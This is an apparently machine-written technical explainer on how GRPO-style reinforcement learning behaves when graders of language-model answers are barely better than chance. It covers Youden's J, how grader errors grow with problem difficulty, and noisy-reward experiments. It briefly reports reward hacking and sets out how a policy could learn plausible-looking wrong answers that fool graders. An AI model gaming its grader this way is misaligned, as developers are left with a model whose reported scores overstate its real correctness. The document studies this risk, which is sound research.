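# What reinforcement learning teaches a language model when rewards on hard prompts are barely better than chance

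## Rewards, graders and what near-chance accuracy means

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use these methods to make it reason better, write working code or follow instructions. In this setting the model is called a *policy*, because what matters about it is the probability it gives to each possible answer to a prompt. The score the grader gives an answer is the *proxy reward*, as distinct from the *true reward*, which is the score the answer deserves. The update uses only the proxy reward.

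A grader's score can come close to matching correctness when the answer is a single number, but the two may agree less on harder work. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, expect that as programming problems get harder, the tests that check solutions will cover less of what matters, until passing them is almost unrelated to whether the program works. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, note that developers are applying the same methods to medicine, science and open-ended writing. Anyone who wants to train models on work that people and their tools cannot check well needs to know what a model learns from a score that is right only slightly more often than a coin flip.

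### The training loop

Most of the experiments on this question use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a cheaper variant of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization. The older algorithm needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. One round goes like this:

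1. The policy writes a group of G answers to one prompt. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made the recipe popular, used 16.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward, often simply 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".
3. The training program computes each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group.
4. An update to the policy's parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

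For answer i with reward r_i, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where m is the mean of the group's G rewards and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.

Suppose the policy writes four answers and the grader accepts only the first. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The first answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. If the grader had accepted two of the four, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. If it had accepted all four or none, every reward would have equalled the mean and the prompt would have contributed no update. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for any group with accept-or-reject rewards, the update points from the rejected answers towards the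 accepted ones, and its strength is the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when all the rewards are the same.

The advantages are calculated from the grader's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are correct. If the first answer was wrong and the second right, the wrong one still gets +1.73 and the right one −0.58. An accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted, and a lone accepted answer in a group of 16 gets about +3.87. On a prompt the policy seldom solves, that lone acceptance may well be a grading mistake.

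In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, where nearly all the rewards agree. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, so the advantages in the group of four become +0.75 and −0.25. An evenly split group produces the strongest update under either rule, but without the division the updates weaken more steeply towards the extremes, so hard prompts count for less.

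Clipping and a *KL penalty* both restrain changes to the policy. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of an answer. The KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself, usually the model as it stood when training began. Shao and colleagues weighted this penalty at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* weighted it at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current policy every 400 steps. The usual reason for the penalty, according to Liu and colleagues, is that a learned reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and the penalty helps keep the policy near such answers. They use a rule-based checker instead, so they consider the penalty unnecessary and drop it.

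### Three kinds of grader

An *automatic checker* is a program that grades a model's answers. For a mathematics problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with a key; for a programming problem, it runs the code against tests. Researchers often call it a verifier, and call training on its results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

A *learned reward model* is a neural network, usually a language model with its last layer changed to output a number instead of text. It learns from examples of better and worse answers. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had another of their language models compare each pair four times, shuffling which answer came first. They kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

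*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines an *AI judge* as a language model with instructions or a list of criteria to apply to another model's output. Judges are cheaper and faster than people, but they tend to favour their own text, and the order in which two answers are presented can affect which one they prefer. The kinds can overlap, as in the example above, where the reward model learned an AI judge's preferences.

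The DeepSeek developers used checkers for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. They didn't use reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to get high scores from such models without doing the task well, which is called *reward hacking*. Even for general requests, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

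Whether a grader has a *reference answer* matters at least as much as which kind of grader it is. A grader with a trusted answer key or test suite only has to check the answer against it, which is easier than solving the problem. It can still make mistakes, because a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and the key itself may be wrong. Reward models normally have no reference, and neither do many AI judges, so they have to grade from the prompt and the answer alone. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that grade this way, reasoning about a problem and a proposed solution before giving a verdict. It found that the verdicts depend partly on how hard the problem is.

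A prompt can be hard because models rarely answer it correctly or because the grader cannot judge the answers reliably. Zhou and colleagues measure the first kind of difficulty by the *pass rate*, the share of a model's sampled answers to a prompt that are correct. They estimate it from 64 samples per model and then average over models. The two kinds of difficulty do not always occur together. Finding the prime factors of a large number is difficult, but checking them takes one multiplication. A capable model may usually write an acceptable summary of a long legal file, but a judge that has not read the file may still have to guess whether the summary is acceptable.

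### Putting a number on a grader

Take first a grader that only accepts or rejects. Its *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference between them is *Youden's J*, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating medical tests:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has J = 0, whether it accepts everything, nothing or a random half. A grader with a negative J accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

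Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why this difference is the quantity to watch. If a share x of the answers is correct, the grader accepts a share FPR + J·x of them. Take a grader that accepts 40% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that J = 0.1. When a policy improves from 20% correct to 30% correct, its acceptance rate creeps from 32% to 33%. Ten points of real progress show up as one point of reward. The same scaling holds inside a GRPO group. As Gupta and Joshi point out, subtracting the group's mean removes the constant part, the FPR, and what remains of the contrast between right and wrong answers is the true contrast multiplied by J. (The division by the standard deviation then adds a further factor.)

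Benchmarks for reward models and judges usually report something else, *pairwise accuracy*. Each test item holds a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the standard measure: how often the grader ranks the two as the answer key does. Chance is 50%. For an accept-or-reject grader there is a simple conversion between this number and J. Let the grader judge a correct and a wrong answer separately, so that one verdict has no bearing on the other. Three things can happen:

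- It accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one, with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The ranking is right.
- It does the reverse, with probability (1 − TPR) × FPR. The ranking is wrong.
- It gives both the same verdict, with probability TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR). A coin flip splits the tie, and half of these rankings come out right.

Adding the first probability to half of the third, the products cancel and leave

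$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2} = \frac{1+J}{2}$$

So a pairwise accuracy of 55% means J = 0.1, 60% means 0.2, and 75% means 0.5. The grader from the last example ranks 28% of pairs correctly, ranks 18% the wrong way round and ties on the remaining 54%. Counting each tie as one half gives 28 + 27 = 55%. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) also counts ties this way for AI judges. If ties counted as zero, this grader would score 28% and look far worse than chance. Ties are rare for a reward model that gives each answer a finely graded score, so pairwise accuracy applies directly, whereas J depends on the score threshold for accepting an answer.

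Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide to a grader's usefulness on hard prompts. Suppose the policy's pass rate is 5%. A grader that rejects everything is right 95% of the time, but its J is 0 and the policy learns nothing, because every answer in a group gets the same verdict. A grader that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones is right only 80% of the time, yet its J is 0.6. Accuracy can mislead in practice too. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 answers, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. One was 90% accurate and the other 85%, but the less accurate judge had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, because it caught many more violations.

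A low pass rate also makes accepted answers less likely to be correct. If 50 of 1,000 answers are correct, the grader with J = 0.1 accepts 20 correct answers and 285 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct 6.6% of the time, against 5% for an answer picked at random. Even the grader with J = 0.6 accepts 190 wrong answers along with 40 correct ones. With either grader, training reinforces mostly wrong answers on such prompts, and any improvement has to come from the grader accepting correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

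The J that matters for training is the one within each prompt, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. A J pooled across prompts can be misleading. For example, a grader might accept every answer to an easy prompt with a 90% pass rate and reject every answer to a hard prompt with a 10% pass rate. Pooled over an equal number of answers to each, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 10%, so its J is 0.8. But all answers to the same prompt get the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

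### Random and systematic error

J does not measure which answers the grader gets wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The standard way to simulate such errors is to flip verdicts at random. An error is *systematic* if it also depends on some other property of the prompt or the answer. The paper's examples include a checker that rejects correct answers in a certain format, one that accepts any number close enough to the right one, and one that accepts every answer containing the word "python". By this definition, a grader that errs more often on harder problems also makes systematic errors, although a policy can hardly exploit them because it does not choose its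 prompts.

Consider two graders, each of which marks the same 100 answers to one prompt. Twenty answers are correct. Of the wrong ones, 40 are plausible, with a tidy derivation and a confident conclusion, and 40 are visibly muddled. The first grader makes only random errors, and on average its verdicts come out as follows:

| Answers | Number | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 12 | 8 |
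| Wrong but plausible | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong and muddled | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The second grader takes tidiness for a sign of correctness:

| Answers | Number | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong but plausible | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Wrong and muddled | 40 | 4 | 36 |

Both graders accept 60% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so both have J = 0.1 and a pairwise accuracy of 55%. A benchmark built from these answers would score them the same. But the second grader ranks a correct answer above a muddled one 75% of the time, and above a plausible wrong one only 35% of the time. It gives correct answers an average reward of 0.6 and plausible wrong ones 0.9.

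The difference grows once the policy starts to change. The first grader's J stays at 0.1 whatever mixture of wrong answers the policy produces. The second grader's J depends on that mixture. If training removes the muddled answers and leaves the plausible ones, the second grader's J falls to −0.3, even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

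## How graders err as prompts get harder

In the last example, a grader's J fell from 0.1 to −0.3 because the policy's answers changed while the grader stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues measured how much real graders' error rates vary with the problem and with the model that wrote the answer. They had 15 language models (GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters) each write answers and grade the answers of all 15. The 12 benchmarks they used supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 in natural-language reasoning, which were multiple-choice questions on logic, argument and graduate-level science.

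The researchers scored the graders against each problem's known answer, which the graders did not see. A problem counted as hard if the 15 models had a low average pass rate on it. The graders judged eight of each model's answers to each problem, four right and four wrong when the model had produced enough of each.

### Hard problems and rejected correct answers

Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The share of correct answers that graders accepted fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest in all three subject areas. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. According to Gupta and Joshi, graders in this study rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest group and 49.0% in the hardest. If a grader accepted 30% of wrong answers in every group, its J would fall from 0.69 in the easiest to 0.21 in the hardest.

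Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a grader without an answer key tends to solve the problem itself and compare results, so it rejects a correct answer when its own solution is wrong. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match again. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, the grader, calculated 1/5 and marked the small model's answer wrong.

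To see how common this was, the researchers had another model read GPT-4o's written reasoning on 5,000 correct answers at each difficulty level and look for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. These mistakes became more frequent as problems got harder, and on hard problems they appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections. That makes them a major cause, but most of the false rejections must have another cause.

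Zhou and colleagues compared how well models solve mathematics problems with how well they grade answers to them. They measured grading by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. This equals (1 + J)/2, which is also the pairwise accuracy of an accept-or-reject grader, so chance is 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose nearly linearly with the grader's ability to solve them. On hard problems, with average pass rates of 10% to 30%, it levelled off near 65%, or a J of about 0.3. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems with pass rates of 20% to 30% and Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%, yet they graded about equally well. The researchers suspect that a grader has to solve most problems of a given kind before further skill helps it grade them.

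On hard natural-language reasoning, balanced accuracy was below 50%. This follows from solving and comparing when there are only a few options to choose from. Suppose a question has k options, and the grader picks the right one with probability q and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong ones. It accepts an answer only if the answer matches its own pick. Its TPR is then q, and its FPR is the chance that it lands on the same wrong option as the policy, (1 − q)/(k − 1). So

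$$J = q - \frac{1-q}{k-1} = \frac{kq-1}{k-1}$$

J is zero when the grader does no better than guessing (q = 1/k) and negative when it does worse. A grader that always answers a three-option question incorrectly has a J of −0.5 and a balanced accuracy of 25%. With ten options, its J is only −0.11, and with an open-ended answer, J can hardly fall below zero unless the grader and policy tend to make the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues give the three-option case, and their data match this pattern. Graders fell below chance on the reasoning questions, many of which have three or four options, but not on mathematics or the ten-option knowledge questions.

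### Stronger models and accepted wrong answers

The other kind of error, accepting a wrong answer, depends mainly on which model wrote the answer. For this comparison, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so that strong models' errors did not all come from harder problems. As a grader, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other graders also rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger models. The graders accepted most correct answers from every model, and slightly more from the stronger ones. A grader that rejects 17% of wrong answers can't have a J above 0.17 or a balanced accuracy above 58.5%, even if it accepts every correct answer.

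Weak models' wrong answers often contain errors that a grader can spot. Llama-3.1-8B, asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, noted that one combination gives an odd sum, later counted it as even, and concluded that the probability was 1. The grader caught the contradiction. When a strong model makes an early mistake, such as missing a case, the rest of its solution tends to follow consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks tidy even though the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers, and found that stronger models made fewer of these errors. This fits the explanation that strong models' wrong answers are harder to catch because they contain fewer visible errors, but the researchers did not test the cause directly by removing such errors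 from an answer and grading it again.

Graders that reason at length before giving a verdict do somewhat better. Zhou and colleagues tested two, and both caught more wrong answers on easy problems than on hard ones, which the ordinary graders did not do consistently. But both also rejected fewer wrong answers as the writer got stronger.

How often a grader accepts wrong answers depends on whether it belongs to the same model family as the policy, as well as on how strong it is. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared models from several families as graders. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves and their own family more often, and those from other families slightly less often. A developer who replaces a grader with a stronger model from the policy's family may therefore get more false acceptances.

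Graders that run tests have the same weakness. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the original tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with a much larger set treated as ground truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, and across 17 models this rate was strongly correlated with the model's ability.

Learned reward models are a partial exception. With a fixed threshold for acceptance, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more wrong answers from the larger model, about as many as expected by chance. The fixed threshold had favored the larger model because its answers, both right and wrong, scored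 higher overall. A uniform rise in scores doesn't change GRPO's advantages if training uses the raw scores, but it can if a fixed cutoff first converts them to 1s and 0s.

### Graders with an answer key

Graders do much better with an answer key. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested graders on 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer, one correct answer and one wrong answer. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% with the reference and 78.9% without it, a fall in J from 0.92 to 0.58. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which used questions about solar-cell materials, Claude Opus rejected 2.3% of correct answers with the reference and 30.7% without it.

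Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench-Hard, a harder set of 1,000 answers. Graders see the reference answer in both sets. The team also trained policies with some of these graders.

| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
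| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 43.2% |
| math-verify (rule-based) | 67.0% | 76.0% |

The drop can't be attributed to harder questions, because the test answers were selected for disagreement among judges. Yan and colleagues collected about 1.45 million answers from 18 models, had five judges grade them, and kept answers on which the judges split three to two. People then labelled a sample. Two or three of the five judges are wrong on each of these answers, so their average accuracy has to be between 40% and 60%, however easy the question. Three of the five, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, are in the table. All five averaged 60.6% on the finished set, just over the limit, which is possible if some verdicts changed between the filtering and the test. The scores of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b are better evidence because these models weren't used in the selection, but their scores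 will also be lower wherever they make the same mistakes as the five judges.

The mix of answers also changed. In the hard set, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a grader that rejects everything scores 70.9%, less than two points below GPT-4o. This may be why math-verify's score rose while the scores of all the language models in the table fell, since rule-based checkers of its kind mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

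Selecting items by disagreement probably has a similar effect elsewhere. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the judge GLM-5.3 was right on 98.0% of the test items in the "nearly agree" group and 62.3% of those in the "ambiguous" group. A judge with high average accuracy on these benchmarks can still be not much better than a coin flip on some set of answers, but the benchmarks don't measure how large that set is on the prompts a developer wants to train on.

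### Newer graders

Most of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the plateau at 0.65 is not a fixed limit. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on proofs of olympiad-level problems that experts had already marked. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or a J of 0.53 to 0.75. The smaller models lagged mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Some repeated the faulty step and approved it, and others supplied the missing argument and gave the proof credit for it. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. A strict step-by-step prompt made graders reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points.

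Weaker graders can be close to useless on hard proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a test with gpt-oss-120b, a model chosen to be modest so that the test would imitate problems beyond a grader's reliable ability. The grader had to accept at least 95% of valid proofs. On two of three sets, a single judge could meet that requirement only by accepting every proof, so it caught no invalid ones. A vote over 16 samples caught between 36% and 38% of the invalid proofs on those two sets.

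*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compares judges across difficulty levels by how well they agree with a program's marking of tool-calling tasks, in which a model has to call the right software functions in the right order. When GPT-5 judged a small model's attempts without seeing the correct solution, its agreement fell from 87.3% on easy tasks to 82.0% on medium and 73.3% on hard ones. When it could see the solution, agreement still fell, from 86.0% on easy tasks to 76.9% on hard ones. A reference solution therefore reduces the effect of difficulty but does not remove it, at least when comparing an answer with the reference is itself complicated.

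Some new graders err towards rejection. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that 19 language models wrote to check the work of AI agents. The programs, including those by the top-ranked model, GPT-6-astra, rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On average, they accepted 79% of valid solutions on tool-calling tasks and 40% on code. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

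### Error rates that move during training

If these patterns carry over to training, a grader's J will not stay where a developer measured it. Take a policy that starts with 20% of its answers correct and ends with 50%. Let the grader's FPR rise from 32% to 83%, as Qwen2.5-72B's did between the weaker and the stronger model, and let its TPR rise from 90% to 98%. (The TPRs and pass rates are invented for the example.)

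| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20% | 50% |
| Accepted answers | 44% | 91% |
| J | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 41% | 54% |

The average reward rises by 47 points while accuracy rises by 30. If the policy had learned only to make its wrong answers more coherent, with accuracy stuck at 20%, the grader would still have accepted 86% of its answers by the end. The contrast between right and wrong answers shrinks to about a quarter of its original size. The false rejections on hard prompts also remain, to the extent that they come from the grader's failure to solve those prompts, because training the policy does not improve the grader.

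Retraining the grader can recover some of the loss. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using only answers from weaker models. On olympiad-style mathematics, all of these judges were less accurate on answers from stronger models than on answers from weaker ones. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points. Iyengar advises remeasuring a grader's error rates whenever the model it grades changes.

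All these comparisons use different models to stand in for one policy at different stages of training. A policy in training differs from a newly released stronger model because the updates push it towards whatever its grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed sets of answers therefore understate the errors a grader makes during training, but they found no study that had measured this directly.

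## Random reward errors and the speed of learning

When a grader's errors are random and J is positive, the policy can raise an answer's chance of acceptance only by making it correct. No real grader errs purely at random, but experiments with randomly flipped verdicts show how a weak signal affects learning when the policy cannot exploit the grader's errors.

### How the signal shrinks

Let r* be an answer's true reward, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the proxy reward. Since TPR equals FPR + J, one line gives the average proxy reward for both kinds of answer:

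$$E[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, m. Averaged over the grader's random errors, m is FPR + J·m*, where m* is the share of the group's answers that are correct. The FPR cancels:

$$E[r_i - m] = J\,(r_i^* - m^*)$$

In a group of four with one correct answer, a perfect grader gives the correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25, before any division by the standard deviation. A grader that accepts 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones has J = 0.1, so the average advantages shrink to +0.075 and −0.025. The advantages in a single group are usually much larger. If the grader accepts two of the four answers, for example, each accepted answer gets +0.5, whether it is right or wrong.

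El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that, with random reward errors, the average update in Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, is exactly J times the one a perfect grader would produce. With GRPO the factor is J·σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the proxy rewards. For the 55/45 grader, σ and σ̃ are about equal at a pass rate of 50%, so the update shrinks to a tenth of its clean size. At a pass rate of 2%, σ is 0.14 while σ̃ is still about 0.5, so it shrinks to about 3%. GRPO normally gives a rare correct answer a very large advantage, but only if the grader rejects the other answers, and this one accepts nearly half of them.

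### Why the cost grows as 1/J²

A developer could make up for smaller updates with a higher learning rate, but that would also magnify the random part of each update, so the size of the signal relative to the noise is what matters.

Suppose a policy has two approaches to a kind of problem, one correct 60% of the time and the other 40%. Under a perfect grader, their acceptance rates differ by 20 points, which is twice the standard error with 48 answers from each approach. The 55/45 grader accepts 51% of answers from the better approach and 49% from the worse one. For this two-point gap to be twice its standard error, the policy needs about 5,000 answers from each approach, roughly a hundred times as many.

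The signal from N answers grows as J·N, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only as √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to J√N, so keeping it constant as J falls requires N to grow as 1/J². Compared with J = 1, this means four times as many answers at J = 0.5, 25 times as many at J = 0.2 and 100 times as many at J = 0.1.

This rule assumes that the rewards are about equally noisy with either grader, which is roughly true when pass rates are middling. On hard prompts, the 55/45 grader does even worse by comparison. If the two approaches succeed 4% and 1% of the time, a perfect grader needs about 215 answers from each to tell them apart by the same standard, because nearly all its rewards are zero and so vary little. The 55/45 grader needs about 220,000 answers from each, a thousand times as many.

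### "Rate or Fate?"

Rad and colleagues turned the scaling by J into a model of a whole training run. They group a policy's possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring approaches, each right or wrong, and follow p, the total probability of the wrong ones. With one right and one wrong approach, p changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the grader's rewards at that p. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the policy unlearns what it knew. At exactly zero, p has no tendency to move either way.

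The title refers to the claim that, for any positive J, errors change the rate of learning but not its fate, so a policy trained with a poor grader ends up where one trained with a perfect grader does, only later. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That estimate ignores the change in σ(p), so it is too low for hard prompts, as the 2% example above shows. The slowdown also grows late in training. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, the policy's remaining error eventually falls as the inverse square of training time, and cutting it tenfold requires a run about three times as long. If the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, the error falls only as the inverse of training time, and the same cut requires a run ten times as long.

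The factor p²(1−p)² makes improvement on hard prompts slow with any grader. For a near-chance grader, σ(p) hardly changes with p, so a prompt with a 2% pass rate improves about 160 times more slowly than one with a 50% pass rate. With a perfect grader, the ratio is about 46.

In the model, when there are several right approaches, the most likely one displaces the others. Meanwhile, the wrong approaches become more equal in probability, which slows their removal.

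The doubling at J = 0.5 is smaller than the fourfold increase derived above because the equation describes a policy's average path and leaves out sampling noise. At J = 0.1 and an unchanged learning rate, the policy needs ten times as many steps to cover the same distance, and random movement accumulates over all of them. To keep that movement as small as in a clean run, the developer must also make each batch ten times larger or cut the learning rate to a tenth. Either way, training then takes a hundred times as many answers.

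The model also assumes small updates and at least some chance of a correct answer at the start. The equation allows the grader's error rates to change during training, but Rad and colleagues tested only fixed ones. The model treats each prompt separately, whereas in a real network an update from one prompt changes the answers to others.

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python on 10,239 problems. They ran each program against its tests, then flipped results at random, independently for each answer. Training used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, and used 594 other problems for validation.

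| J | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy rose clearly when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. These results support the prediction about direction. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so the claim that all positive values of J lead to the same endpoint remains untested. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on what longer runs would do.

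Up to that point, the gains were roughly proportional to J. The run with J = 0.7 achieved 73% of the clean run's gain, and the two with J = 0.3 achieved 40% and 23%. If the same pattern held, J = 0.1 would have added less than one point, which would be hard to distinguish from the 0.6 points gained at J = 0.

The policy learns at different speeds from the two graders with J = 0.3 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. At the starting pass rate, the grader that makes only false rejections accepts about 4% of answers, so the few answers it accepts, all correct, get large advantages. The equation implies the policy should at first learn 2.3 times as fast from this grader as from the one that makes only false acceptances. With groups of eight, the ratio shrinks to about 1.25, because nearly three quarters of the false-rejection grader's groups contain no accepted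 answer and produce no update.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the equation implies, since it gives similar speeds for +0.1 and −0.1. Rad and colleagues suspect that answers got longer as the policy deteriorated. The training code gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit, which would have lowered the effective J further. A grader with J = −0.1 has a pairwise accuracy of 45%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so a small error in measuring the grader can hide whether training will lead to slow learning or collapse.

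### How slower learning becomes a lower endpoint

Developers stop training when the budget runs out, so a slower run usually ends at a lower accuracy. A KL penalty can lower the final accuracy even with unlimited time, because the policy stops improving once the penalty for moving away from the reference policy balances the effect of the reward. Rad and colleagues added the penalty to their equation and found a single stable point. That point is better than the reference policy if J is positive, worse if negative and the same if zero.

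El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the resting point is strictly lower with random errors than without them. Their formula for the final pass rate x can be written as

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \ln\frac{x_0}{1-x_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(x)}$$

where x₀ is the reference policy's pass rate, β is the weight of the penalty, and σ(x) is again the standard deviation of the grader's rewards. For the 55/45 grader, the last term is about 0.2/β. With β = 0.1, a prompt that starts at a pass rate of 20% stops improving at 65%. With β = 0.04, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, it reaches 97%, but a prompt that starts at 1% stops at 60%. A perfect grader would bring all of these close to 100%. The penalty therefore matters most on hard prompts, and at the much smaller weights common in later work it hardly matters in this model. Too little training is then the likelier reason for a low endpoint.

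At J = 0, the rewards carry no information about correctness, but the policy still changes because some answers in each group get positive advantages by luck. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The typical size of the fluctuations shrinks as 1/√G, where G is the group size, so larger groups slow the drift but don't stop it.

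In this approximation, the expected pass rate stays the same, but the fluctuations shrink to zero as the pass rate approaches 0 or 100%, so a policy that gets there tends to stay. If training continued long enough, a prompt that started with a 20% pass rate would have about a one-in-five chance of ending up always answered correctly, and would otherwise end up always answered incorrectly. Average accuracy over many prompts would not change, but the policy would have lost its variety on each of them. A KL penalty keeps pulling the policy back toward the reference copy.

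### Flipping rewards by question

Flipping a share f of verdicts in both directions gives TPR = 1 − f and FPR = f, so J = 1 − 2f. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried values of f from 0 to 50% on 57,000 mathematics problems. They trained without a KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization, the older algorithm with a second network. For each question, they randomly flipped the rewards for all four answers or for none.

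Qwen2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of the rewards flipped (J = 0.2). Training collapsed when 50% of the rewards were flipped.

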